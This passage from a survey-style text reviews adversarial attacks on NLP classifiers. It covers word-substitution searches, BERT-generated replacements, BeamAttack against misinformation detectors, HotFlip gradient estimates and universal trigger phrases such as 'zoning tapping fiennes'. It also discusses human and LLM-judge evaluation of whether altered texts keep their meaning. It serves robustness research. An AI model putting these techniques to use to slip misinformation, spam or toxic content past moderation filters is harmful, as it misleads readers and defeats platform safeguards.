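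Each of the 60 "particles" is an altered text that starts with one random replacement. The program stores the best version of each particle so far and the best text in the whole swarm. In every round, a particle may copy words from its own best text and then from the swarm's best. The probability of copying from its own best falls from 0.8 to 0.2 over the search, while the probability of copying from the swarm's best rises from 0.2 to 0.8. The particles therefore explore separately at first and converge later.

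For each word position, a number v called the velocity sets the chance of copying the word, through the function sigmoid(v) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ). Its update rule is

v ← ωv + (1 − ω)[I(p, x) + I(g, x)],

where x is the particle's current word, p and g are the words in its own best text and in the swarm's best, and ω is a weight that shrinks during the search. I equals 1 if the two words match and −1 if they differ. Taken literally, this makes a particle less likely to copy a word that differs from its own, which is the reverse of what the method needs, so the signs are probably a misprint. After copying, a particle may also change a word at random, with probability max(0, 1 − 2m), where m is the share of words it has already altered. Random changes stop once half the text is different.

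Zang and colleagues report a success rate of 100% against an LSTM on long film reviews. However, the searches differ greatly in how many queries they need. Yoo and colleagues give formulas for how the number of queries grows, and the last two columns below apply them to a short text and a long one, with T = 10, b = 8, a population p of 60 and g = 20 rounds.

| Search method | Queries grow with | 20 words | 200 words |
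|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking the words once | W · T | 200 | 2,000 |
| Greedy | W² · T | 4,000 | 400,000 |
| Beam | b · W² · T | 32,000 | 3,200,000 |
| Genetic | g · p · T | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Particle swarm | g · p · W · T | 240,000 | 2,400,000 |

Real attacks usually need far fewer queries than the formulas give, because they stop at the first success and the constraints eliminate many candidates. The formulas still show why ranking is popular for long texts. They also show that the number of queries in the genetic search doesn't depend on text length, because the search alters one word per copy in each round.

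### Comparing attacks in the same search space

Researchers who propose a new search method often change the transformation or the constraints as well. Jin and colleagues compared TextFooler with the genetic attack on long film reviews and reported success rates of 99.7% for TextFooler and 97.0% for the genetic attack. But TextFooler filters candidates with a sentence encoder and considers up to 50 neighbours of a word, while the genetic attack filters them with a language model and considers eight. We therefore can't tell whether TextFooler searches better or has more candidates to choose from.

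Yoo and colleagues separated the two effects by running every search method in the same three search spaces. The first takes replacements from counter-fitted vectors and requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between the old word and the new one. It also requires a score of at least 0.9 on BERTScore, which compares two texts token by token. The second takes replacements from HowNet and keeps the BERTScore requirement, but has no similarity test for individual words. The third takes replacements from WordNet and requires a similarity of at least 0.9 as measured by the Universal Sentence Encoder. In all three, the new word must be the same part of speech as the old one.

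The table gives their results for BERT on reviews from Yelp, a site where customers rate businesses. Each cell has the attack success rate, followed by the average number of queries per successful attack.

| Search method | Counter-fitted vectors | HowNet | WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking, random order | 29.9% (61) | 72.3% (279) | 53.9% (118) |
| Ranking by gradient | 33.2% (55) | 77.6% (189) | 53.7% (94) |
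| Ranking by unknown-word token | 33.2% (187) | 92.3% (344) | 55.3% (232) |
| Ranking by deletion, as in TextFooler | 33.7% (189) | 91.9% (364) | 54.3% (238) |
| Ranking as in PWWS | 35.3% (259) | 95.1% (1,300) | 58.2% (395) |
| Genetic | 37.6% (5,098) | 89.3% (11,015) | 62.1% (8,257) |
| Greedy | 39.5% (810) | 93.2% (3,668) | 63.2% (1,480) |
| Beam, b = 4 | 42.0% (2,857) | 95.0% (10,766) | 65.9% (5,033) |
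| Beam, b = 8 | 42.7% (5,546) | 95.6% (19,810) | 67.3% (9,674) |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% (20,279) | 96.6% (62,346) | 74.9% (28,971) |

Greedy search succeeded on 39.5% of texts with replacements from counter-fitted vectors and on 93.2% with replacements from HowNet. With counter-fitted vectors, the best search method in the table raised the success rate by only 7.7 points over greedy search and took 25 times as many queries. Even changing words in random order with HowNet's replacements beat that result by 25 points. Someone who introduced a mediocre search method together with HowNet could easily credit the method with a large improvement that came from HowNet.

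The similarity thresholds matter as much as the source of the words. Jin and colleagues reported that their attack reduced BERT's accuracy on Yelp from 97.0% to 6.6%, a success rate of about 93%. Yoo and colleagues got 33.7% with the same ranking and the same kind of vectors. The trained models and test texts weren't identical, but most of the gap probably comes from Yoo and colleagues' stricter limits on similarity. So an attack's success rate depends on the search space at least as much as on the search method or the victim model. A high rate could also mean that the space contains many replacements that change the meaning, but this can't be determined from the rate alone.

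The choice of search method hardly affected the success rate on short texts in the strictest search space. For one-sentence film reviews, beam search with b = 8, the genetic algorithm and the particle swarm all succeeded against BERT on 21.8% of texts, using 175, 516 and 2,413 queries respectively. They had probably found nearly all the adversarial examples that the constraints allowed.

The more elaborate methods gained little from their extra queries. The particle swarm needed 6.3 times as many queries as beam search on average, leaving out one extreme case, and its success rate was only 1.2 points higher. The genetic algorithm used more queries than beam search in 11 of 15 comparisons and had a higher success rate in one. Alzantot and colleagues had defended their use of a population by showing that it raised the success rate from 52% to 97%, but they compared it with a weak baseline that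 picked the words to change at random.

PWWS used more queries than plain greedy search in 8 of the 15 comparisons, and its success rate was 2.5 points lower on average. Yoo and colleagues recommend ranking for long texts or when queries are limited, beam search for texts of a sentence or two, and beam search or the particle swarm when the number of queries doesn't matter. Beam search also changes fewer words. In the first search space, it altered 3.2% of the words in a Yelp review, compared with 6.9% for ranking by deletion.

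Jin and colleagues found that their attack became far less effective without the ranking. The results in the table seem to conflict with this, since random order scores less than four points below ranking by deletion in the first space and almost the same in the third. But Jin and colleagues held the share of changed words fixed, so a random choice used most of its changes on unimportant words, while Yoo and colleagues let the search continue until it succeeded or ran out of words. A good ranking therefore mostly reduces the number of words an attack has to change, though with HowNet it also raised the success rate by about 20 points.

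### Replacements from a masked language model

A word's neighbours in an embedding space are the same in every sentence. TextFooler therefore turned "One man shows the ransom money to the other" into "One man testify the ransom money to the other", because "testify" is close to one sense of "show". BERT can propose words that fit their surroundings because it is a masked language model, meaning that it was originally trained largely to predict words that a special mask token had replaced.

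Two attacks from 2020, BAE and BERT-Attack, use BERT to generate replacements, and the classifier they target is often a version of BERT too. Garg and Ramakrishnan's BAE replaces tokens and inserts new ones, according to *Breaking BERT* (2025). Li, Ma and colleagues presented BERT-Attack in *BERT-ATTACK* (2020).

A word that fits the gap may have the wrong meaning. *A Context Aware Approach for Generating Natural Language Attacks* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2020) gives the example of "I love this movie", where BERT may well predict "hate" if the attacker masks "love". The paper's attack gives BERT the original sentence followed by the masked copy, so the input still contains the missing word. It then discards candidates whose counter-fitted vectors are too far from the original word's.

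Li and colleagues generate replacements by running BERT on the intact sentence, without masking the word, and taking the most probable predictions at each position. The original word still influences these predictions. For sentiment tasks, they also remove antonyms with a synonym dictionary. One run produces candidates for the whole text, whereas masking requires a new run for every word. When the tokenizer splits a word into pieces, the program has to combine the predictions for each piece, and a language model ranks the combinations by how natural they look. With 50 predictions for each of three pieces, there are 125,000 combinations.

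The rest of BERT-Attack resembles TextFooler. It ranks words by masking them one at a time, then works down the list. On long film reviews, BERT-Attack reduced BERT's accuracy to 11.4% by changing 4.4% of the words, while TextFooler reduced it to 13.6% by changing 6.1%. BERT-Attack needed 454 queries, compared with 1,134 for TextFooler. On Yelp, BERT-Attack changed 4.1% of the words and TextFooler changed 12.8%. Results on entailment were mixed when the attacker could edit only the second, shorter sentence of each pair. TextFooler was stronger on the SNLI dataset, leaving 4.0% accuracy compared with 7.4% for BERT-Attack, but BERT-Attack was slightly stronger on MultiNLI.

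Since the two searches are so similar, the improvement must come mainly from the search space. On the four classification datasets, BERT-Attack's texts were at least as similar to the originals as TextFooler's, as measured by the sentence encoder, so by that measure Li and colleagues didn't achieve their success by using cruder replacements.

Maheshwary and colleagues report smaller gains on short reviews, where their attack reduced BERT's accuracy to 10.7% and TextFooler reduced it to 11.5%. The clearest difference was in grammar. Their attack increased grammatical errors by 0.7%, compared with 1.26% for TextFooler. In the sentence "This film is a portrait of grace in this world", TextFooler replaced "portrait" with "spitting", while their attack replaced it with "sketch".

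### BeamAttack on misinformation classifiers

Social media companies use classifiers to find misleading posts, so people who spread such posts have a reason to look for harmless-looking edits that evade detection. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025) attacked an LSTM, BERT, and an adversarially trained version of RoBERTa. They used five tasks: recognizing propaganda, false claims, rumours on Twitter, misinformation about COVID-19, and unreliable news (judged by its style).

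One attack extends the earlier BeamAttack, which combines beam search with a masked language model. At each important word, the program makes new versions of each of the k texts it has kept by trying b proposed replacements. It can also delete the word or leave it unchanged. It then keeps the k versions that most lower the original label's score, and continues until it has several that change the label. A separate model, BLEURT, picks the one closest in meaning to the original.

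The abstract gives the attack's success rate as over 99%, but the paper's analysis gives 97.16% across all tasks and models. The attack almost always succeeded on four of the tasks. On the rumours task, it succeeded 80% of the time against BERT and 87% against RoBERTa, compared with 44% and 41% for BERT-Attack.

To achieve this, BeamAttack made 15,458 queries per text for rumours against RoBERTa, whereas BERT-Attack made 951. BeamAttack made over 10,000 per text even for propaganda, where the texts average only 22 words. A platform would probably notice someone submitting the same post 10,000 times with small changes, so an outsider would more likely attack a substitute model and hope that the altered text also fools the platform's model.

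Most of those queries weren't needed to change the label. On 30 propaganda texts, a beam of 10 changed RoBERTa's label 93% of the time with 531 queries, and a beam of 20 changed it every time with 1,334. Widening the beam to 100 took 16,500 queries and only made the altered texts somewhat more similar to the originals (the similarity score rose from 0.56 to 0.63).

Fazla and colleagues also tried a more careful way of ranking words, using LIME, which explains predictions by making many altered copies of a text and fitting a simple linear model to the victim model's responses. On some tasks this gave adversarial texts slightly closer to the originals, but it needed far more queries. In a trial on rumours against BERT, it had a 70% success rate and used 16,343 queries per text, compared with 90% and 5,947 for the simpler ranking.

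The search inserted "facts" in 559 cases and "advertisement" in 488, which suggests that the classifiers had learned to treat these words as signs of reliable or commercial text. Some edits were absurd, such as changing "together" to "pants" in "Rage Against the Machine stopped being together". Human judges found that only 7% of a sample from the fact-checking task kept the original meaning. That task is hard for any word-replacement attack, because changing one noun in a claim can change whether it is true.

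The success rates also combine two kinds of error. Someone spreading false news wants a classifier to accept it, and gains nothing when the classifier rejects a true story. Jin and colleagues found that TextFooler could easily make a real article look fake to a classifier but had much more trouble making a fake article look real. An overall success rate may therefore overstate the danger from the people most likely to use the attack.

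### When the attacker sees only labels

All of these attacks depend on scores. With labels alone, the ranking step gives almost every word an importance of zero.

An attack program that sees only the predicted label can work backwards. It first replaces many words at random until the label changes, which gives a clumsy adversarial example. It then restores the original words one at a time, keeping each restoration if the label stays wrong. If the first version of a 20-word review has eight replacements, one pass over them takes eight queries and might leave three. The program can then try closer synonyms for those three. It can measure similarity to the original without querying the model, so it needs queries only to check that the label is still wrong after each change.

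This resembles the label-only method for images that moves along the border between two labels. It is weakest at the start, because random replacements in a strict search space may never change the label, leaving the program with nothing to improve.

### Adding phrases and rewriting whole sentences

Word replacement is only a small part of what an attacker can do to a text. *AdvExpander* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) inserts phrases and leaves the existing words unchanged. It parses a sentence to find places where a modifier would be grammatical, such as after "most people". A neural network trained on a large collection of text then generates modifiers for each place, and beam search keeps those that mislead the victim model.

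In one of their examples, BERT correctly recognized two questions about little-known vehicle accessories as paraphrases. When the program added "whom I interviewed" after "most people" in both questions, BERT labelled them as different. Adding the same words to both questions doesn't change the correct answer, as long as the phrase makes sense in context.

The attack reduced the accuracy of all five models tested to well below chance. Two of the models had certificates against word substitution. These certificates remained valid, but they did not cover inserted phrases.

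A paraphrase changes the whole sentence. In 2018 Iyyer and colleagues trained a network to rewrite sentences in a requested grammatical form. Shao and colleagues point out that this method doesn't steer the rewriting towards the victim model's mistakes, so an attacker has to generate paraphrases and see which ones work. In 2020 Yoo and colleagues still described attacks on phrases and whole sentences as little studied.

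Large language models make such rewriting much easier, because an attacker can request it in plain language. Of the four parts, the language model supplies the transformation, and the search can be as simple as generating rewrites until one changes the label. The attacker can also give the victim model's scores to the language model and request another version. The constraints are harder to carry over, because the share of changed words means little when every word may be new, and a part-of-speech check can't match words that have no counterpart in the original. That leaves only a comparison of the two whole texts, and its errors are no longer limited by the small number of edits.

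Fazla and colleagues suggest a more modest use, having a large language model choose the individual replacements. Unlike RoBERTa filling a gap, the large model could take the original word's meaning into account, which might prevent substitutions like "pants". They did not test this, and running a large model would add computation to an attack that already makes thousands of queries.

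## Whether the altered text still means the same

One film review called its subject "always watchable yet hardly memorable", and BERT correctly labelled it negative. TextFooler changed "hardly" to "just", and BERT labelled the new version positive with a score of 99.8%, which the program counts as a successful attack. But "just memorable" is much milder criticism, and some readers would take it as faint praise, so the new label may be right. If it is, BERT made no error, and this example is not evidence about its robustness.

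The program has only a similarity score, so it can't detect when the altered text no longer means the same as the original. The success rates in the previous section may therefore include many such cases.

Morris and colleagues illustrate their four kinds of constraint with a line from Shakespeare, "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

- Changing "summer's" to "winter's" violates the constraint on semantics, because the line now means something else.
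- "Shall I compares thee" violates the constraint on grammar, although the meaning is still clear.
- "Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day?" violates a limit on overlap, because too many characters differ from the original.
- "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning and the grammar but violates non-suspicion. Shakespeare never used "gonna", so a reader may guess that somebody has tampered with the line.

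### Asking people about two published attacks

Morris and colleagues tested the designers' claims that TextFooler and the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues satisfy these constraints. For each combination of attack and dataset, ten paid online workers judged each of 100 successful examples. The workers saw the original and altered texts side by side, with the differing characters highlighted, and rated the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

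Morris and colleagues required an average rating of 4 ("agree"). TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28, slightly above "not sure", and the genetic attack's averaged 2.70, slightly below it.

TextFooler's developers had reported a much better result. They asked two judges per text whether the original and altered versions were similar, and the answers for short film reviews averaged 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1. Morris and colleagues attribute such scores partly to the wording of the question, because people tend to call two sentences similar when most of the words match, even if the meaning differs.

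Human ratings are noisy even with a good question. On average, only about five of the ten workers chose the same option out of the five. *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes a useful control, in which workers also rated pairs of identical texts. The paper suggests that workers may have had more trouble recognizing identical texts when they were long.

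Morris and colleagues checked grammar with LanguageTool, an open-source program. It found more errors in the altered version than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic attack's. Many were errors that people rarely make. Across 3,115 pairs of texts, for example, cases of "a" before a plural, as in "a grates, lanky flick", rose from 20 in the originals to 294 in the altered versions.

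In a test of suspicion, workers read a shuffled mix of real and altered one-sentence reviews and judged which ones a computer had changed. They were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They caught 57% of the texts TextFooler had altered and wrongly suspected 18.6% of the real ones.

### Thresholds that match human judgement

Morris and colleagues then built TFAdjusted, which searches in the same way as TextFooler but accepts fewer replacements. They used human judgments to set its thresholds. One survey asked whether replacing one word with another generally preserves a sentence's meaning, and from the answers they chose a minimum cosine similarity of 0.9 between word vectors. They then generated texts at five levels of sentence similarity, from 0.95 to 0.99, and found that at 0.98 the average judge agreed that the meaning was intact. TFAdjusted also rejects any version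 in which LanguageTool finds a new error.

| Attack on BERT | Meaning rating, TextFooler | Meaning rating, TFAdjusted | Success rate, TextFooler | Success rate, TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| One-sentence film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| Entailment, SNLI | – | – | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Entailment, MultiNLI | – | – | 95.1% | 14.8% |

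The success rate fell from over 80% to under 20% on every dataset. Workers' accuracy at spotting the new texts also dropped, from 69.2% to 58.8%. The word threshold had the largest effect. Removing it alone raised the success rate on Yelp from 5.3% to 74.6%, while removing the sentence threshold raised it to 22.9% and removing the grammar check to 5.8%.

Morris and colleagues conclude that models are relatively robust to synonym attacks that preserve meaning and grammar. I don't think the figures fully support that conclusion.

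A text with a similarity of 0.97 fails the test whether or not a person would see a change in meaning, so success fell both because TFAdjusted rightly excluded invalid texts and because it excluded valid ones by mistake. In ten randomly chosen cases, TextFooler succeeded nine times and TFAdjusted once. In one of the cases where only TextFooler succeeded, it changed "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", which many readers would accept.

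The remaining successes still matter because in most of them people agree that nothing important has changed, as with "film" and "films", yet BERT's answer changes. Their number is also a minimum. Under the same constraints, the genetic search raised the success rate on one-sentence reviews from 10.6% to 12.0%, although it needed 4,432 queries per text instead of 27. Neither search includes paraphrases, which could change far more of the words while preserving the meaning.

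### Better similarity scores

In *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022) blame the similarity score more than the threshold. Sentence encoders learn largely from context, so they tend to confuse opposites, as ordinary word embeddings do. The Universal Sentence Encoder, which TextFooler uses, gives "This movie is so good" and "This movie is so bad" a similarity of 0.90. Replacing "good" with "tasty" gives 0.89, so no threshold could accept this harmless change while rejecting the reversal of meaning.

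Their own encoder combines seven small classifiers trained on labelled data, such as reviews with ratings and sentences sorted by emotion. If C₁ to C₇ are the vectors that the classifiers produce for a sentence S, its embedding is their average:

e(S) = (1/7) Σ Cₖ(S).

A classifier that separates praise from complaint learns to distinguish "good" from "bad". With this encoder, the similarity is 0.63 for "bad" and 0.95 for "tasty".

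Herel and colleagues also introduced a "real" attack success rate, which counts only successful attacks that keep the text's meaning. Five annotators rated up to 100 successful examples per attack on a scale from 1 to 4, and an example counted if its average was at least 2.5. On one-sentence film reviews, TextFooler with its usual encoder had a success rate of 96.4%. The annotators accepted about 43 of 100 examples, so the real rate was 41.5%. On Yelp, the success rate was 90.5% and the real rate was 7.2%.

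The new encoder raised the real rate to 61.4% on film reviews and 36.7% on Yelp. Some of this gain may not carry over to other tasks, since one of the seven classifiers had been trained on Yelp reviews. The annotators were also asked whether the sentences had "similar meaning", the kind of wording Morris and colleagues had warned against. Even the real rates may therefore be too high.

Still, 41.5% is far above the 10.6% that TFAdjusted achieved on the same kind of review. The victim models differ, but the gap suggests that strict thresholds discard many valid examples.

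Averaging scores across the sentences of a longer text can also hide a change in meaning. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) describes attacks on misinformation classifiers. People judged that the altered texts kept their meaning in only 11% of cases. One edit turned "a professional athlete" into "a professional maid". The automatic BLEURT scores were much more favourable, partly because the program split long texts into sentences and averaged the results. If nine sentences of an article score 1.0 and the tenth, which now contains a false claim, scores 0.2, the average is still 0.92.

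An encoder is also a neural network, so it has its own adversarial examples. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) proposes attacking the similarity checks directly to see how easily they fail. An ordinary attack sometimes fools these checks by accident, because it tries hundreds of versions of a text and keeps one that passes the check and changes the label. A version that reverses the meaning can meet both conditions if the encoder misses the reversal.

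### The same label without the same meaning

For a classifier, a change in meaning matters only if it changes the correct label. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, tested for label changes separately from changes in meaning. They showed 378 people reviews of up to 50 words, some of them altered by one of nine word-based attacks, and asked whether each was positive or negative.

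People gave the expected label to 88.78% of the original texts and 71.86% of the altered ones, a difference of about 17 percentage points. The paper's headline figure, that people put 28.14% of altered texts in a different class, therefore includes ordinary disagreement of the kind that also occurs with unaltered reviews.

People chose the expected label only 55.4% of the time for texts altered by BAE and CLARE, which both take replacements from a masked language model. This is little better than guessing. For TextFooler the figure was 85.9%, not significantly different from the figure for the original texts. Yet when people compared TextFooler's texts with the originals, they rated how well the meaning was preserved at only 2.47 out of 4. TextFooler evidently often changes what a review says without changing whether it is favourable. In one of Morris and colleagues' examples, "mildly entertaining"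 became "marginally comical". A sentiment classifier should give both phrases the same label, but a translation system should not treat them as equivalent.

People suspected that a computer had altered 60.33% of the adversarial texts, compared with 21.43% of the originals. They were much more likely to suspect texts whose meaning was unclear: 86.8% of the least clear texts, compared with 25.5% of the clearest. They also reported that the attack had added grammar errors in 40.6% of cases. The grammar checker LanguageTool found errors in only 17.7% of the altered texts, so such tools can miss much of what readers notice.

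Dyrmishi and colleagues also report that people were less suspicious of texts with grammar errors, which would be surprising. The questionnaire asked whether a text followed the rules of grammar, so "yes" meant it had no errors, and the researchers may have interpreted the answers backwards.

Awkward wording in altered texts is partly a result of the task of fooling a classifier by replacing words. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people attempted this task. They succeeded about half the time, and under similar constraints their texts were about as natural and grammatical as those from attack programs.

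### Human filtering in AdvGLUE

Researchers can also let an attack produce any text and then have people remove the invalid ones. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) used this method in *Adversarial GLUE* to build AdvGLUE, an altered version of a standard set of language tests. Automatic filters first kept only texts that fooled three different models and, for word-level attacks, had at most 15% of their words changed. Five workers then labelled each remaining text, which stayed in the benchmark if at least four of them agreed and their label matched the original.

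The detailed figures do not support the abstract's claim that around 90% of the examples either changed the meaning or misled the annotators. For word-level attacks on sentences from film reviews, 61.5% of examples failed because they did not fool all three models, and 16.0% because they changed too many words. The annotators rejected only 12.0% of the total.

The workers saw only the 22.5% of altered texts that had passed the automatic filters, and they rejected between 53% and 71% of those across the five tasks. They did so more often because they disagreed with each other than because they agreed on a new label. These percentages don't apply to attacks in general. A text whose meaning has changed is likely to change the predictions of all three models, so the first filter may have raised the share of invalid examples.

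Misspellings preserved meaning much better than synonyms. On the film reviews, workers rejected about 22% of the TextBugger examples they saw and 63% of TextFooler's. A reader can usually work out what a misspelt word was, but can't tell which word a bad synonym replaced.

### Language models as judges

Human judgement is slow and expensive, so researchers have started to use large language models instead. *S1-Evo* (2026) includes an audit of 400 successful attacks that added misleading material to a text. Three models, including GPT-5, classified the original answer as still correct under the task's rules for an average of 96.75% of the texts.

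How much that figure means depends on how often the judges wrongly approve a text. Let v be the true share of valid texts, a the share of invalid texts that a judge accepts, and b the share of valid texts that it rejects. The judge will then report

v(1 − b) + (1 − v)a.

A judge that accepted every valid text and nine in ten invalid ones would rate 96.75% of the texts as valid even if only 67.5% were. This is an extreme case, but we can't rule it out from the reported figure alone.

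Evidence on the judges' errors comes mainly from a different task, judging whether a model's reply is harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares language-model judges with human labels on replies produced under attack. The judges' accuracy depended heavily on the combination of attack and victim model, and individual judges' scores had no consistent relationship with human ratings. Judging whether a label still applies may be easier, but judges could fail at it for the same reason, which is that attacks produce text unlike the text on which developers usually check them.

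*Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) describes a way to measure both kinds of error. A developer rewrites some texts so that the correct label changes, which should change the judge's verdict, and paraphrases others, which should not. The paraphrases also need checking, because *Jagged Judges* (2026) warns that paraphrases and word substitutions can subtly change the meaning. It tests judges with more trivial edits instead. Those edits would be too easy a test for a judge of synonym attacks, so people would still have to verify a sample of the test pairs.

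### What a real attacker needs

Researchers also disagree about whether an attack has to go unnoticed. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) takes the strict view that people must not easily notice the changes. Zhang and colleagues argue that misspellings and broken grammar make a poor attack on a real system because readers and grammar checkers catch them, but they accept visible errors when the purpose is to make a model more robust.

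The opposing argument is that this standard comes from research on images and does not describe how people attack text. A spammer has no original message to stay close to, and the recipient sees only the version that arrives. If that version gets past the filter and the recipient understands the offer, the attack has worked, however odd the spelling. Morris and colleagues give the example of someone who alters an illegal PDF to evade detection. The people who download it know it has been altered and don't mind, as long as they can read it.

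Dyrmishi and colleagues reply that many attackers also need readers to believe them. They cite a fake news story in which an attack on a detector produced the name "Donald Hobo". The story got past the detector but would convince hardly anyone. They still accept that the right criteria depend on the attacker's situation, and make an exception for systems that don't involve people.

An attacker can also read the output and discard the failures. An attack on 1,000 Yelp reviews would still yield about 72 usable texts at Herel and colleagues' real success rate of 7.2%. A low share of valid examples therefore slows the attacker down, but it badly distorts a comparison between two models if researchers count every changed label as an error.

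When an altered text is compared with the original, the correct label must stay the same, and people should check at least a sample. Grammar matters less, and AdvGLUE keeps texts with errors if the annotators agree on the label. The label must also stay correct in adversarial training, because otherwise the model learns a wrong answer. For translation or fact-checking, the whole meaning must stay the same.

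Testers of a spam or toxicity filter should check whether the intended reader still understands the altered message. They can ignore whether it looks suspicious, unless a moderator reviews the texts. Phishing, fake news and plagiarized essays have to pass as ordinary writing, so testers should also check the grammar and whether the text looks suspicious. If only a machine reads the text, as with the web requests in *WADBERT*, they should check whether the altered request still does what the attacker wants.

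## Attacks that use gradients, and which models resist better

An attacker who can read a model's parameters can estimate the effects of all possible replacements at once, while one who can only query the model has to test each replacement separately. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) showed how to make this estimate for text, and several later attacks reuse it.

### Estimating the effect of a replacement

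Let J be the loss, e_a the embedding of the current token a, and g the gradient of J with respect to that embedding. For a small step d away from e_a,

J(e_a + d) ≈ J(e_a) + d · g.

Replacing a with another token b is a step of d = e_b − e_a, so

change in loss ≈ (e_b − e_a) · g.

Ebrahimi and colleagues write this estimate with one-hot vectors. Replacing a with b removes the 1 at position a and puts a 1 at position b, so the estimated change is the derivative of J with respect to entry b minus the derivative with respect to entry a. This equals the estimate computed from embeddings, because an embedding is the one-hot vector multiplied by a matrix.

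The model runs once forwards to compute the loss and once backwards to compute the gradients for every position in the text. After that, scoring each candidate takes only a dot product.

Suppose a review contains the word "film", whose embedding is (1.0, 0.5), and the gradient there is (0.5, 1.0). The table compares three invented candidates.

| Replacement | Embedding | Difference from "film" | Estimated change in loss | Actual change |
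|---|---|---|---|---|
| movie | (1.2, 0.6) | (0.2, 0.1) | +0.20 | +0.15 |
| picture | (1.1, 0.9) | (0.1, 0.4) | +0.45 | +0.28 |
| flick | (2.0, 1.5) | (1.0, 1.0) | +1.50 | −0.50 |

For "picture", the estimate is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.45. "Flick" has the highest estimate by far, but switching to it lowers the loss. The gradient is the slope of the loss at "film", and "flick" is so far from "film" that the slope changes along the way. (In this example the loss curves downwards, and the actual change is the estimate minus the squared distance.) An attacker should therefore use the estimates to draw up a shortlist, then run the model on the shortlisted texts to find the best one.

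The estimates also become unreliable when an attacker replaces several tokens at once, because each replacement changes the gradients for the others. HotFlip uses beam search and recomputes the gradients after every change. With a beam of 10 and up to 10 changes, this takes about 100 forward and 100 backward runs. Testing every change directly in a text of 200 characters, with an alphabet of 70, would take about 1.4 million forward runs. (Some defences produce misleading gradients, which makes the estimates worse without necessarily making the model safer.)

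Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a character-level network that sorted news stories into four topics. The attack could change up to 10% of the characters, and it succeeded on more than 90% of the stories, even counting only errors made with at least 90% confidence. In one story, replacing "mood" with "mooP" changed the label from world news to science and technology. An attacker who tried random characters and checked the network's scores was much less successful.

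HotFlip was far less effective on words than on characters. Ebrahimi and colleagues required each new word to have the same part of speech as the old one and a similar embedding, and they didn't replace very common words. With one or two replacements per review, they found adversarial examples for only 41 film reviews, 2% of those that a convolutional network had classified correctly. Using gradients speeds up the search but doesn't increase the number of replacements that the constraints allow.

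Within a given search space, attacks that use gradients are much more effective than edits that ignore the model. *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models* (Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad, 2026) cites an earlier test on two Arabic versions of BERT. Gradient-based word substitutions reduced the models' accuracy by 37% and 36%, compared with 7% and 10% for substitutions that ignored the model.

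HotFlip can also help an attacker who won't have access to gradients during the attack. *White-to-Black* (2019) trains a second network on HotFlip's output to produce similar attacks without them.

### One phrase for many inputs

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, used the same kind of estimate to find what they call a universal trigger, a single phrase that causes errors on many texts. Anyone who has the trigger can use it without access to the model and can share it with others.

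If t is the trigger and ỹ is the wrong label the attacker wants, the search tries to minimize

E_x [L(ỹ, f(t; x))],

the average loss for ỹ when t stands in front of each text x. For a three-word trigger, the search starts with "the the the" and adds it to a batch of texts. It averages the gradients over the batch and uses them to shortlist tokens for each position. Then it runs the model with the shortlisted tokens, keeps those with the lowest actual loss, and repeats the process on new batches. Wallace and colleagues found that testing more shortlisted tokens at each position greatly improved the results, which confirms that the estimates alone aren't reliable enough.

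The search produced the trigger "zoning tapping fiennes" for an LSTM that classified film reviews. Adding these words to the start of positive reviews reduced the model's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. The search excluded words that express sentiment, since these might change the correct label. Accuracy was lower with longer triggers, falling from 46% with one word to 13% with ten.

Adding the word "nobody" to the start of the second sentence in entailment pairs reduced accuracy from about 90% to at most 0.5% on all three models tested. "Nobody" can reverse the meaning of a sentence and so change the correct answer, but "championship", which negates nothing, also reduced accuracy to below 1% on the same models.

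The cause was a pattern in the training data, a set of sentence pairs called SNLI. Wallace and colleagues measured how strongly each word was associated with each label:

PMI(word, label) = log [p(word, label) / (p(word) · p(label))].

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is high when a word and a label occur together more often than they would by chance. "Nobody" had the highest PMI with the contradiction label. The researchers then skipped the search and added other words with a high PMI. Adding "no", "tv" or "naked" reduced one model's accuracy on entailment pairs to 2.26%, 1.45% and 3.77%, respectively. An attacker who has the training data may therefore not need gradients.

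Triggers were much less effective at changing contradictions to another label, with average losses of 8 to 19 points. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models predict entailment when the two sentences share many words. A fixed trigger can't add the right shared words to every pair.

They also attacked question-answering models that select an answer from a paragraph. For "where" questions, they added "new york" to the start of each paragraph, surrounded by other words chosen by the search. The model answered "new york" to 46.7% of 478 questions. When the researchers shortened each question to "where?", the trigger worked every time. The model seems to have relied heavily on finding something that looked like a place, and little on the rest of the question.

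A person or a simple filter can easily notice a phrase like "zoning tapping fiennes". *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) reports triggers that look natural to people, and *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) describes an attempt to create such triggers for sentiment analysis.

### Turning the choice of words into a continuous problem

Another way to use gradients is to let the input be a mixture of words during the search. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, give each position in the text a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The model receives the average embedding,

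e(π_i) = Σ_j π_ij · e(j),

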